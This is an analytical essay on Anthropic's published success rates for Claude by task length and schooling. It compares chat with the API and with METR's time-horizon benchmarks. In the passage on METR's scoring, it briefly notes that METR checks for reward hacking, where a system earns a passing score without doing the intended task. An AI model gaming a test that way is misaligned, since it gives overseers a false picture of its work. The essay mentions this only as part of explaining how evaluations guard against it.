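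Outside researchers can do only some of these checks, because Anthropic released no ratings of individual conversations. But they could compare success with a measure of schooling that doesn't depend on the transcripts. For a separate analysis of jobs, Anthropic trained a small model to predict the education a task requires from its O*NET description, using the education levels of US occupations. For example, the model assigns 17.7 years to searching for laws and court decisions relevant to a case, even though O*NET lists that task under legal secretaries. If success also fell as these predictions rose, Claude's impression of a prompt's difficulty could not have produced both the schooling estimate and the success rating.

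## How far does success fall as tasks get harder?

On the API, Claude's success rate fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. In chat, it was 70% for tasks whose prompts need less than a high school education to understand and 66% for tasks at college level. Appel and colleagues report these figures for November 2025:

| Success rate | Claude.ai | API |
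|---|---|---|
| All records | 67% | 49% |
| Less than high school (under 12 years of schooling) | 70% | not quoted |
| College level (16 years) | 66% | not quoted |
| Tasks under an hour | not quoted | about 60% |
| Tasks of five hours or more | not quoted | about 45% |
| Software development requests | 61% | not quoted |
| Personal life management requests | 78% | not quoted |
| Task length at which the fitted line reaches 50% | about 19 hours, by extrapolation | 3.5 hours |

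The report charts success on both platforms against both schooling and task length, but its text gives rates by schooling only for Claude.ai and by length only for the API. The 4-point fall in chat and the 15-point fall on the API therefore can't be compared directly. The last row of the table, which compares the platforms on the same measure, also shows a much slower decline in chat.

About two thirds of chat conversations succeeded, compared with slightly fewer than half of API records. Anthropic's summary that Claude generally succeeds at the tasks people give it is therefore true only of chat.

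The largest difference in the table is 17 points, between personal life management requests and the lower-scoring software development requests. Both come from the same chat product in the same week. The software group contains about 148,000 conversations, or 15% of the chat sample, and the rest of the sample has an average success rate of 68%.

Neither complexity measure accounts for much of that 17-point difference. Software prompts needed 4.7 more years of schooling to understand. If tasks below high school level average about 10 years, success in chat falls by roughly 0.7 points per year of schooling, which would explain about 3 points. Software requests were also an hour and a half longer, which would explain another point or two at the rate of decline estimated below. Most of the difference therefore comes from something else, which could be Claude's real performance or how visible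 its failures are.

### How Anthropic drew the lines

Each of the 20 dots on the task-length chart shows the average length, in hours, and success rate of 5% of the O*NET tasks with at least 100 conversations. The dashed line is a linear regression, the straight line that fits the data most closely. The schooling chart works the same way, with years of schooling in place of task length.

The cutoff of 100 conversations limits the sampling error in each task's success rate. If Claude truly succeeds at half of the requests under some task, the rate measured from 100 conversations will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and occasionally by 10. Averaging many tasks into one dot removes most of this error.

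Averaging success rates within groups of tasks hides real variation. A dot at 55% could represent tasks that all succeed about 55% of the time, or a group where half succeed 35% of the time and half succeed 75%. Twenty dots can therefore lie close to a line even when task length is a poor predictor of whether Claude will succeed at a particular task.

The success charts appear to count each O*NET task once, however common it is. Appel and colleagues mention no weights for these charts, though they do weight tasks by number of records in a chart on how people collaborate with Claude, and explain this in the caption. Correcting software errors accounts for about one in ten API records, or roughly 100,000 in the sample, but without weights it has the same influence on the line as a task with 100 records.

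### How steep are the lines?

The text of the report doesn't give the slopes, but its figures allow a rough reconstruction. For the API, suppose that tasks under an hour take 30 minutes on average. Success then falls from 60% at half an hour to 50% at 3.5 hours, or about 3.3 points per hour:

API success rate ≈ 50% + 3.3 points × (3.5 − hours)

This formula gives 45% at five hours, matching the reported figure. But that figure covers tasks of "five hours or more", which must average more than five hours. If they average six, the decline between the shortest and longest tasks is about 2.7 points per hour, so the slope could easily be off by half a point or more.

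The report gives only one point on the Claude.ai line by length, the crossing at about 19 hours. A slope needs a second point, and the simplest choice is the chat average of 67% at 3.1 hours. Success then falls 17 points over about 16 hours, or roughly 1 point per hour:

Claude.ai success rate ≈ 50% + 1.1 points × (19 − hours)

By these estimates, the success rate on the API is about 15 points lower for five-hour tasks than for half-hour tasks. In chat, it is about 5 points lower. Chat's success rate is about 10 points higher than the API's at half an hour and about 20 points higher at five hours. The platforms also differ in what counts as one task, since each API record is a single exchange.

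The 3.5-hour figure is better supported than the 19-hour one because Anthropic has API data for tasks both shorter and longer than 3.5 hours. The 19-hour figure, for chat, comes from extending the line beyond the data, so it depends heavily on the slope. The line would reach 50% at about 24 hours if success in chat fell by 0.8 points per hour, and at about 16 hours if it fell by 1.3.

A straight line also can't hold for very long tasks, because at 19 hours the API formula gives a success rate slightly below zero. The real decline must level off somewhere, but the chat data don't show how often Claude succeeds at tasks that would take a person two or three working days.

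Anthropic said in its summary of the January report that it would track this indicator in later reports. The main texts of its March and June 2026 reports give no new success rates by task length, so there is no published trend yet.

### Why is the API average below the line?

The average API task would take a person 1.7 hours. The formula gives a success rate of about 56% for tasks of that length, but the overall API rate is 49%.

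An error in the estimated slope can't explain this, because any line that falls with task length and reaches 50% at 3.5 hours must be above 50% at 1.7 hours. Even a gentler decline of 2.7 points per hour gives 55% at 1.7 hours.

A curved relationship can't explain the mismatch either, because a standard regression line always passes through the average of its data. If Anthropic had weighted every API record equally, its line would have passed through 49% at 1.7 hours. The line and the overall average must therefore use different weights or different records.

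The weights are an obvious possible cause of the gap. If the most common tasks have unusually low success rates, they pull down the average over records but barely affect a line that counts every task once. The report gives the share of API records in several groups, which is enough to calculate how low each group's success rate would have to be to produce the whole gap if all other records succeeded 56% of the time.

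| Group of API records | Share of records | Success rate that would explain the whole gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting software errors | about 10% | none: even at 0%, the overall rate would be 50.4% |
| Ten most common tasks | 32% | about 34% |
| All computing and mathematical tasks | 46% | about 41% |
| Records with no matching O*NET task | perhaps 12% | about 0% |

The 12% in the last row is an inference. Appel and colleagues put computing's share of API records at 46% in one chapter and 52% in another, and office work's share at 13% and 15%. Both differences would fit if the higher figures leave out about 12% of records, most likely those that Anthropic could not match to a task. Such records count toward the overall success rate but can't appear in the chart of O*NET tasks, which also leaves out every task with fewer than 100 records.

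Computing tasks probably explain part of the gap. In chat, software requests scored 7 points below everything else. The same difference on the API would lower its overall success rate by about 3 points, a little under half of the gap. The difference may well be larger on the API because, according to Anthropic's March report, Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. A call that only opens a file or runs a test may look unfinished when Claude judges it alone.

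Several causes could together explain the gap even if none of them is extreme. For example, with hypothetical success rates of 49% for computing tasks, 25% for unmatched records and 56% for everything else, the overall rate would be 49%.

The gap could also come from how Anthropic counted unclassified records. If it included them in the overall rate but left them out of the rates for each task, the two figures would differ even if Claude did equally well in both. About one record in eight would have to be unclassified to lower the rate from 56% to 49%.

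Anyone can test these explanations with the public dataset. According to Anthropic's documentation, the dataset lists the number of API records for each O*NET task, how many succeeded, how many have no classification, and their average human-only time. A researcher could fit the line once with every task counted equally and again with tasks weighted by their number of records. If the weighted line came close to 49% at 1.7 hours, common tasks with low success rates would be the main cause. If it stayed near 56%, the cause would more likely be the records missing from the chart or the unclassified ones.

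The 3.5-hour figure describes a typical kind of task, with rare and common kinds counted equally. A line with the same slope that passed through the API average would reach 50% at about 1.4 hours, so half of ordinary API requests may fail at a much shorter length than 3.5 hours. The 1.4-hour figure is only a rough indication of how much weighting matters, because a line weighted by how common each kind of task is might also have a different slope.

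The Claude.ai slope has a related weakness, because its reconstruction assumes that the Claude.ai line passes through the average. If the line were 3 points higher at 3.1 hours, success would fall by about 1.3 points per hour rather than 1.1. If it were 7 points higher, as on the API, success would fall by 1.5 points per hour, which is still less than half the API's rate.

### Comparing kinds of work

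The charts compare kinds of work, so the API slope means that success is about 3.3 points lower, on average, for kinds of work that take an hour longer. The pattern could be quite different for longer and shorter tasks within one kind of work.

Suppose translation requests take an hour on average and succeed 70% of the time, whether they involve a paragraph or a book. Database design requests take four hours on average and succeed 55% of the time, regardless of size. A chart of these two tasks would show success falling by 5 percentage points per hour, although making either job longer would not change its success rate.

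The chart could also hide a decline that exists within each group. If success fell by 10 points per hour within both translation and database design, but Claude were much better at database work overall, the two averages could be equal and the chart would show no decline. Assuming that a pattern among group averages also holds inside the groups is called the ecological fallacy.

Claude probably fails more often on longer versions of the same job, since there are more steps at which something can go wrong. But within debugging or contract review, the success rate could fall by more or less than 3.3 points per hour.

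Anthropic plots success against length and schooling separately, but longer tasks also tend to be more technical, which may explain some of the decline with length. The kind of work can affect the two charts differently. Software requests in chat have a low success rate and are close to average in length but well above average in schooling, so they probably add more to the decline with schooling than to the decline with length. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to analyze length, schooling and kind of work together, using data on individual conversations.

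### Countries and US states

Anthropic also compared countries and US states by the average schooling needed to understand their prompts. It included countries with at least 200 conversations in the Claude.ai sample and states with at least 100. Success rates were lower in countries with more demanding prompts, as the task charts would suggest, but higher in US states with more demanding prompts.

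Anthropic then repeated the comparison while holding nine other measures constant:

- income per person
- Claude's autonomy
- the share of automated use
- the shares of work and coursework
- the time tasks take with and without AI
- how often a conversation contains several tasks
- whether users could have done the task alone

With these controls, the positive relationship among the states was no longer statistically significant.

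Anthropic suggests that more educated populations may have lower success rates because they attempt harder tasks, while education may make no difference to success within a more uniform population. This is plausible, but the schooling measure is based on prompts, not the people who write them. A country's average could be high because its users are highly educated or because its few users are mostly programmers and students.

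Countries also differ in other ways that could affect success. Where people use Claude more, prompts need more schooling to understand, but the tasks are shorter and users leave fewer decisions to Claude. Richer countries have more personal use, and poorer ones have more coursework. A simple comparison of schooling and success therefore can't isolate the effect of schooling.

The state-level result doesn't show whether success rises, falls or stays the same as tasks get harder. With only about 50 states and nine controls, a real relationship could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Two of the controls also measure how long tasks take, so they remove part of the difficulty the comparison is meant to study.

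The reversal shows that success can rise with schooling when the groups also differ in other ways. If only prompt difficulty mattered, success would fall with schooling among states, as it does among countries and tasks. The same caution applies to the task charts, because the kinds of work also differ in who requests them, how clearly people can describe them and how visible their failures are.

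Users' experience with Claude is one such difference. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic used a sample from February to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Their prompts were also harder, and the schooling needed to understand them rose by almost a year for each additional year since signup. If experienced users bring more of the hard tasks and also get better results, success in chat will appear to fall less steeply with difficulty than it would for any one user.

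That analysis also compared conversations within the same O*NET task and the same narrow group of requests, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, which the January charts did not do. Within these groups, the advantage of experienced users shrank from about 5 points to 3, so some of the original difference came from the kinds of task they chose. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the use case and the country, the advantage was about 4 points.

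Anthropic could use the same method to study complexity, with task length or schooling in place of experience. It would then compare a ten-minute debugging request with a five-hour one, rather than debugging with other kinds of work. Outside researchers can't do this with the public files.

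## Why does Claude succeed more often in chat than through the API?

Claude's success rate is 67% in chat and 49% through the API. Three differences could each contribute to this 18-point gap. Users can correct Claude before a chat ends, an API record may contain only a fragment of a job, and the two platforms receive different kinds of work.

Task length makes the gap harder to explain, because API tasks were shorter on average and so should have succeeded more often. If chat tasks had been as short as API tasks, chat's success rate would have been about 1.5 percentage points higher, based on a rough estimate of how success varied with task length in chat. Appel and colleagues also report that Claude.ai users were more likely than API users to bring tasks they couldn't have completed alone.

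### Does conversation help?

Anthropic suggests that Claude succeeds more often in chat because users can clarify what they want, correct mistakes and work toward a solution over several turns. Directive interactions, which have little back-and-forth, made up 32% of chat conversations, compared with 64% of API records.

Appel and colleagues also suggest that success falls more slowly with task length in chat because conversation lets users break a long job into smaller steps and check each one before going on. As an illustration, the table below assumes that Claude gets each step right 95% of the time and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job. It compares a user who never intervenes with one who catches and fixes half of the mistakes.

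| Steps in the job | Success without correction | Success if the user fixes half of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% |

Correction barely changes the success rate on the one-step job but adds 24 points on the longest one, so success falls more slowly as jobs get longer. In the November data, the gap between chat and the API also seems to grow with task length. Step-by-step correction could explain that growth, but it doesn't explain as well why success rates already differ by roughly 10 points on half-hour tasks.

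Users seem to put more effort into more valuable work. Anthropic's June 2026 report compared work conversations by the pay of the matching occupations, and those in the best-paid third had 1.53 times as many turns as those in the lowest-paid third. These data are from spring 2026 and include Cowork, an Anthropic product that can work on its own for hours, so they are only suggestive evidence of what chat users did in November.

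None of this shows that the extra turns cause success. People also keep writing because Claude's first answer was bad, so long conversations may include many of the hardest cases.

### When conversation makes models worse

Experiments in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) seem to contradict Anthropic's explanation. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. The tests covered six tasks, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school math problems.

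One math problem is to find how long a boy needs to accumulate 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a separate language model played the user. It first asked only how long it would be until the boy was ready, then gave the numbers one at a time, revealing at most one piece of information per turn. The tested model could answer at any turn, and the conversation ended when it answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal.

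Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. On average, models scored 39% lower when they received the instruction in pieces than when they received it all at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 78% to 66% on Python functions and from 94% to 35% on database queries. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

The models kept 95% of their original performance when the team put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, so the rewording did not cause the problem. The models' main mistake was to answer too early. They guessed the missing details, then kept using those guesses after the user had supplied the real ones. In a smaller test with two OpenAI models, even splitting an instruction into two messages caused the problem.

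These results suggest that the API should have the higher success rate if its customers write complete instructions. Developers often refine a prompt before running it thousands of times, while chat users may start with a partly formed idea.

However, the experiment and the Economic Index make different comparisons. Laban and colleagues compared a gradual conversation with a complete opening message. Many chat users never write one, so their realistic alternative to a conversation is a single reply to an incomplete message. Nobody can solve the snowball problem from its first message, because it contains no numbers. A conversation can therefore work worse than a complete opening message and still work much better than a single reply to an incomplete one.

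How the user divides the task also matters. Laban and colleagues tried a seventh task, translating a German document two sentences at a time, and found no loss. Each turn added a small job that the model could finish without revising its earlier work. Anthropic thinks chat users handle long tasks in a similar way. The losses came when each new message changed what the whole answer should be.

The simulated users also never told a model that it was wrong, which real users often do. Repeating all the information at the end recovered part of the loss, raising GPT-4o's average over four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% for complete instructions. A real user who notices that Claude has misunderstood can also repeat the information, or start a new conversation. But real users also leave out information and give up, so Laban and colleagues think their experiment probably understates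 the problem.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop comes from a gap between what users mean and what models understand, disputing the explanation that models lack ability. They report that a method designed to close this gap greatly reduced the losses. If they are right, the benefit of conversation depends partly on how well users explain themselves.

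### Fragments of longer jobs

The API's lower success rate may partly reflect how Anthropic measures success, because the classifier evaluates each exchange on its own, even when the exchange comes from the middle of a session.

Coding agents produce many such exchanges because they work in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent's software sends the request to Claude with a list of available actions, such as opening a file or running a test. Claude replies with an action, and the software carries it out and sends Claude the result in a new request. The loop continues until Claude reports that the bug is fixed, so the programmer's single request may lead to thirty API requests.

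Claude Code works this way. According to Anthropic's March report, it accounted for a large share of the sampled API traffic by February 2026, but the report doesn't give its share for November.

The classifier may label a reply that only opens a file as a failure, because the reply hasn't fixed anything. Seeing the earlier exchanges might not help, since the reply still wouldn't reach the goal they describe. The classifier can also overcount successes. If an agent completes thirty sensible steps but fixes the wrong bug, most of the records would look like successes.

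Sampling by exchange also gives more weight to jobs that need many calls. If nine jobs each succeed in one call and a tenth fails after 31 calls, the agent has completed 90% of its jobs, but the failed job accounts for 31 of the 40 records. If the classifier marked all 31 as failures, the measured success rate would be 22.5%.

Fragments could easily explain a large part of the gap, but they explain all of it only if they are very common or the classifier passes very few of them. If complete API exchanges succeed 67% of the time, as chat conversations do, and the classifier passes 30% of fragments, then fragments would have to make up about 49% of API records to explain the whole gap. If the classifier passed no fragments, 27% would be enough. Computing tasks account for about half of API records, so reaching 49% would require nearly all of them to be fragments, or many fragments from other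 kinds of work.

Fragments could also make success fall faster or more slowly with task length. If Claude estimates the time for the whole bug fix, an unfinished step counts as a failure on a long task, which steepens the decline. If it estimates only the time to open the file, the same step counts as a failure on a very short task. That would flatten the API's decline and help explain why the API does worse than chat even on short tasks.

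### Different kinds of work

Computing tasks made up 52% of API records that Anthropic matched to an occupation, compared with 36% in chat. The API also had more office work (15% vs. 8%) and less teaching and coursework (4% vs. 16%).

The published success rates allow a rough estimate of how much the extra computing work lowers the success rate. Software development requests in chat succeeded 61% of the time. If that rate applied to all computing tasks in chat, the other conversations would average about 70%. Raising the computing share from 36% to 52% would then lower chat's overall rate from 67% to about 65.5%. Even if the extra computing tasks replaced only personal life management requests, which succeeded 78% of the time, the rate would fall by less than 3 points.

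The larger share of work use on the API, 74% against 46% in chat, could matter more. Claude classified 17% of personal life management conversations, 46% of all chat conversations and 64% of software requests as work. Their success rates were 78%, 67% and 61% respectively, which fall almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the share of work use. Extending that line to the API's 74% gives a success rate of about 57%, which would explain more than half of the gap between chat and the API.

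That estimate is probably much too high, because it attributes the entire difference between these groups to work use. The same success rates also lie on a straight line when plotted against the schooling needed to understand the prompts. Work requests may fail more often because they are more technical, or because their failures are easier to see. The public files don't include success rates for work, coursework and personal use, so outside researchers can't test the effect of work use directly.

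### What experienced users contribute

If conversation gives users a chance to improve the result, people who are better at using Claude should succeed more often. In Anthropic's March report, based on a week in February 2026, longer-term users succeeded more often than newer ones, which is some evidence for this.

Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of that report, gives success rates of 73.1% for the longer-term users and 66.7% for the others. Anthropic describes the longer-term users' success rate as 10% higher, which fits these figures only as a relative difference, since the gap is 6.4 percentage points.

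Anthropic then used regressions on individual records to test whether the gap came from what people asked Claude to do. Each conversation counts as 1 if Claude judged it successful and 0 if not. In simplified form, the model is:

success = baseline + *b* × longer-term user + controls

The "longer-term user" term is 1 for people who signed up at least six months earlier and 0 for others, so *b* is the difference in success between the two groups.

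| What the regression controls for | Advantage of longer-term users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 5 points |
| O*NET task and group of similar requests | about 3 points |
| The above, plus model, use case and country | about 4 points |

Experienced users' advantage shrinks by about two fifths in the second regression, which gives each task and request group its own baseline. Choosing easier kinds of work therefore doesn't explain most of the advantage.

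The advantage rises slightly in the third regression, which suggests that experienced users succeed more often even though the added measures show them in less favorable conditions. For example, they used Claude more for work, but Anthropic doesn't identify which control accounts for the rise.

People may learn from practice how to explain a task, spot a bad answer and ask for a correction. The longer-term users also worked more collaboratively. According to Business Data Solutions, they gave one-off instructions in 29% of conversations, compared with 38% for newer users, and worked through revisions with Claude in 28%, compared with 25%. But the regressions don't control for these styles of interaction, so they can't show whether the extra collaboration caused the higher success rate.

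Early adopters may instead have been better at using AI from the start. A programmer who signed up in 2023, for example, may already have known how to write clear instructions. Controlling for the task doesn't remove this difference, because a novice can describe the same kind of task much less clearly.

People who had little success may also have stopped using Claude. Suppose half of all new users succeed 75% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 67.5%. If half of the less successful group quits and everyone else stays, the average among the remaining users rises to 70%, even though nobody has become better at using Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't observe people who signed up a year earlier and left.

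The timing of the sample may also have widened the gap. Anthropic notes that the week overlapped with its Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. It found similar results however it defined a longer-term user, so the six-month cutoff doesn't explain the gap. But changing the cutoff doesn't remove the newcomers from the comparison.

Anthropic could separate learning from the other two explanations by following the same people over time. If people who stayed for a year did better on similar tasks at the end than in their first month, neither the skill they started with nor other people's departure could explain the improvement. Better models could explain it, so the comparison would also have to hold the model constant.

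Even if practice accounted for the full 5 points, it would explain less than a third of the gap between chat and the API. Many API customers are professional developers, who may well have more experience with Claude than the average chat user.

### What the public data can test

With the January dataset's figures for each O*NET task, outside researchers can measure the effect of the task mix much more precisely than the estimate above. A standard method divides the gap into two parts:

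gap = Σ (*p* − *q*) × *c* + Σ *q* × (*c* − *a*)

For each task, *p* and *q* are its shares of chat and API records, and *c* and *a* are its success rates in chat and on the API. The first sum is the effect of the different mix of tasks, and the second is the effect of different success rates on the same tasks. If chat's success rates averaged 64% when weighted by the API's task shares, the mix would account for 3 points of the gap, and differences within tasks would account for the other 15. Records with no matching task or no success rating would need separate treatment.

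Differences within tasks are harder to explain. "Modifying software to correct errors" might cover a whole repair in chat but only one command on the API. Anthropic's data could help test this, because they list the average length of prompts and replies for each API task, relative to the overall average. In the middle of a session, an agent often sends Claude a long history and gets back a short command. If the API did worst, compared with chat, on tasks with long prompts and short replies, a likely cause would be that many API records capture only one step of a larger job. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because sorting long documents into categories also involves long prompts and short replies.

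The public files don't include how many turns a conversation had, where in a session an API exchange came from, which Claude model answered, or how experienced the user was. Researchers therefore can't use them to tell how much of the gap comes from the benefits of conversation and how much comes from judging fragments of API sessions.

Anthropic could test how much later turns contribute to the gap by rating a sample of chat conversations twice, once in full and once cut off after Claude's first reply. If the success rate of the shortened versions fell to around 49%, the later turns would account for most of the gap. Those turns might improve the work or give the classifier more evidence of success, and someone would have to check the work itself to tell which.

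Anthropic already has data on whole coding-agent sessions from its Claude Code study, which covered about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, including the week sampled for the January report. Rating the same sessions both as a whole and one exchange at a time would show directly how much rating exchanges separately lowers the API's success rate.

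## How do these results compare with METR's time horizons?

METR tests AI systems on a fixed set of tasks and reports each system's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Appel and colleagues quote METR's horizons of about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's data, success fell to 50% at 3.5 hours on the API, and would fall to 50% at about 19 hours in chat if the trend continued.

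Sonnet 4.5 is the right model for the comparison because it handled most of the work in Anthropic's samples. Anthropic's API figure is nearly twice METR's figure for that model, and its chat figure is more than nine times as high as METR's.

### METR's method

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, using 170 tasks. Ninety-seven were software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, seven were eight-hour problems in machine learning research, and 66 were single steps of programming work that take at most 30 seconds. One of the shortest tasks is to identify the shell script among four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

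METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that one very slow person can't raise much. METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks for which they had no timed attempts.

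Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. It worked without help, as an agent that could run commands, see the results and try again. Software scored the attempts. Where a task allowed partial scores, the team counted an attempt as a success if its score reached a threshold based on human performance.

In the last step, the team fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0% and 100%, to each system's results:

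success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because the formula uses the logarithm of length, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from eight hours to sixteen.

Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 2 hours, and we can calculate its success rates if we assume that β is 1. For a two-hour task, *t* / *h* is 1, so the success rate is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. For a half-hour task, *t* / *h* is a quarter, so the rate is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. For an eight-hour task, *t* / *h* is 4, so the rate is 1 / 5, or 20%.

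The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*, using a formula from a note on modeling assumptions by METR (2026):

horizon at rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β between about 0.8 and 1.

A model can have a 50% success rate on a group of tasks while always succeeding at some and always failing at others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

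### Two very different declines

METR's horizons have wide margins of error. Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's lead author, writes in a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026) that the margin has historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Sonnet 4.5's true horizon could therefore be anywhere from about one to four hours, a range that includes Anthropic's 3.5 hours for the API.

The two declines differ much more in steepness than in where they cross 50%. The next table compares the curve from the worked example with Anthropic's API results. It places Anthropic's rate for tasks under an hour at half an hour, and its rate for tasks of five hours or more at six hours. The two-hour API figure comes from the approximate line reconstructed earlier from Anthropic's numbers.

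| Task length | METR-style curve with a 2-hour horizon | Anthropic's API data |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 80% | about 60% |
| 2 hours | 50% | about 55% |
| 6 hours | 25% | about 45% |

Success falls by 55 percentage points on the METR-style curve but by only 15 on the API. A logistic curve through the API's first and last figures has a β of about 0.24, roughly a quarter of the value in the worked example. API requests do worse than the benchmark curve on short tasks and better on long ones, so it is partly a coincidence that the two curves reach 50% success at similar task lengths.

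Errors by Anthropic's judge would flatten the measured decline in success rates, but probably not by this much. With the 15% error rates from the earlier example, the METR-style rates of 80% and 25% would appear as 71% and 32.5%, a fall of 38.5 points. Random errors in Claude's estimates of task length would flatten the decline further.

Task length may also predict difficulty less well outside METR's test set. Kwa points to SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, where a job's price didn't correlate with how often a model succeeded. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer would need, and Kwa doesn't know why it didn't correlate with success.

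### What differs between the measurements

| | METR | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | researchers | users and API customers |
| Kind of work | software, machine learning, cybersecurity | anything people ask of Claude |
| Human working time | mostly measured | estimated by Claude |
| Judge of success | automatic scoring | Claude, from the transcript |
| Human help | none | corrections in chat, none visible in an API record |
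| Fitted curve | logistic, in the logarithm of time | straight line, in hours |

Task times in the two datasets aren't quite comparable. METR timed hired professionals who had little background on each task, like a new employee or a freelancer, while Claude is told to estimate human-only time for a professional who already has the background information. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A repair that Claude estimates at one hour could therefore take five or more by METR's measure if it depends on knowing the code. Correcting for this would raise Anthropic's 3.5 hours and widen the gap with METR's 2, although correcting for Claude's general tendency to overestimate times would do the opposite.

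METR also counts work as one long task only if people couldn't easily divide it. It treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A typical long task in its set is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem. Anthropic's measure has no such rule. If a user asks Claude to write forty similar product descriptions, Claude may well estimate a full working day, though no single description takes long and a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. Some of the long tasks in Anthropic's data are probably sets of short ones like this, which would help explain why success falls so slowly.

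METR's automatic scoring has the advantage of running the AI's work, so a program that crashes fails, however confident the AI's closing message was. METR's staff also check suspicious successes for reward hacking, where a system gets a passing score without doing what the task intended. But automatic tests miss much of what an employer would want, such as clear documentation. METR later found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result. Claude can consider those qualities when it reads a transcript, but it usually can't confirm that the program runs.

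The two measures also differ in how much help the model gets. A chat user can correct Claude along the way, whereas none of METR's tasks involves a conversation with a person. The API data isn't a close match either, because each record contains only one response. METR's agents may take dozens of steps before they are scored, and they can fix their own mistakes when a test fails. A fair comparison would need whole agent sessions, which the API sample doesn't identify.

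The range of work also matters, because horizons vary between fields. Kwa reports that they are fairly similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. For making coffee in the real world, Kwa puts Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes. Anthropic's chat data combine essays, recipes, coursework and code, so there is little reason to expect their 50% point, which depends on that mix, to equal a horizon for software alone.

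### Why the 19-hour figure is fragile

The average chat task would take a person 3.1 hours, and Anthropic obtained the 19-hour figure by extending a straight line far past that. This assumes that success keeps falling by the same number of percentage points with each additional hour. METR's formula assumes that success falls by roughly the same amount each time the task length doubles, at least near the middle of the curve. Both assumptions can fit equally well over a narrow range of task lengths and still give very different answers beyond it.

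Suppose that most kinds of chat work average between one and six hours. The line reconstructed from Anthropic's figures gives a success rate of about 70% at one hour and 64% at six. A logistic curve through the same two points stays within about one percentage point of the line between them, so it would be hard to tell from the data which fits better. But the line reaches 50% at 19 hours, while the logistic curve reaches it at about 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

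The choice of curve matters far less for the API because its success rate falls to 50% within the range of observed task lengths. A logistic curve through 60% success at half an hour and 45% at six hours puts the 50% point at 2.6 hours. A straight line through the same points puts it at 4.2 hours, and Anthropic's line, fitted to all its data points, puts it at 3.5 hours.

The 400-hour figure is no more believable than the 19-hour one. The chat data from November 2025 contain too few long tasks to locate the 50% point. They do support the weaker claim that the success rate in chat was still well above 50% for the longest kinds of work people commonly brought to Claude.

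METR's logistic curve is a modeling choice as well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose at a nearly steady rate outside that range. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

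### How users' choices affect success

METR assigns every system the same tasks, including ones the system has no chance of completing, whereas Claude's users choose what to ask. Appel and colleagues name three influences on that choice: whether users think Claude will succeed, how much work it takes to set up the problem, and how much time a success would save. This selection effect can change both the success rate and how fast it falls as tasks get longer.

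When users avoid tasks that Claude is likely to fail, its measured success rate rises. Suppose Claude succeeds 80% of the time on half of all ten-hour jobs and 20% of the time on the other half, so its true success rate is 50%. If users bring all of the promising jobs but only a quarter of the unpromising ones, the measured rate is 68%. If Claude also succeeds at 80% of one-hour jobs and users bring all of those, the measured rate falls by 12 points between one-hour and ten-hour jobs, while the true rate falls by 30.

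The potential time saved can have the opposite effect on the slope. A user gains on average from asking Claude if

chance of success × time saved > time spent on setup and checking

If a job would save ten minutes but takes five minutes to explain and check, it is worth trying only if Claude has at least a 50% chance of success. A job that would save five hours and takes 15 minutes to explain and check is worth trying at a 5% chance. Users who reason this way will try long jobs even when success is unlikely and bring short ones only when they expect success, which makes the decline in success on longer tasks look steeper than it is. But long jobs can take much longer to explain, which makes them less worth trying when success is unlikely.

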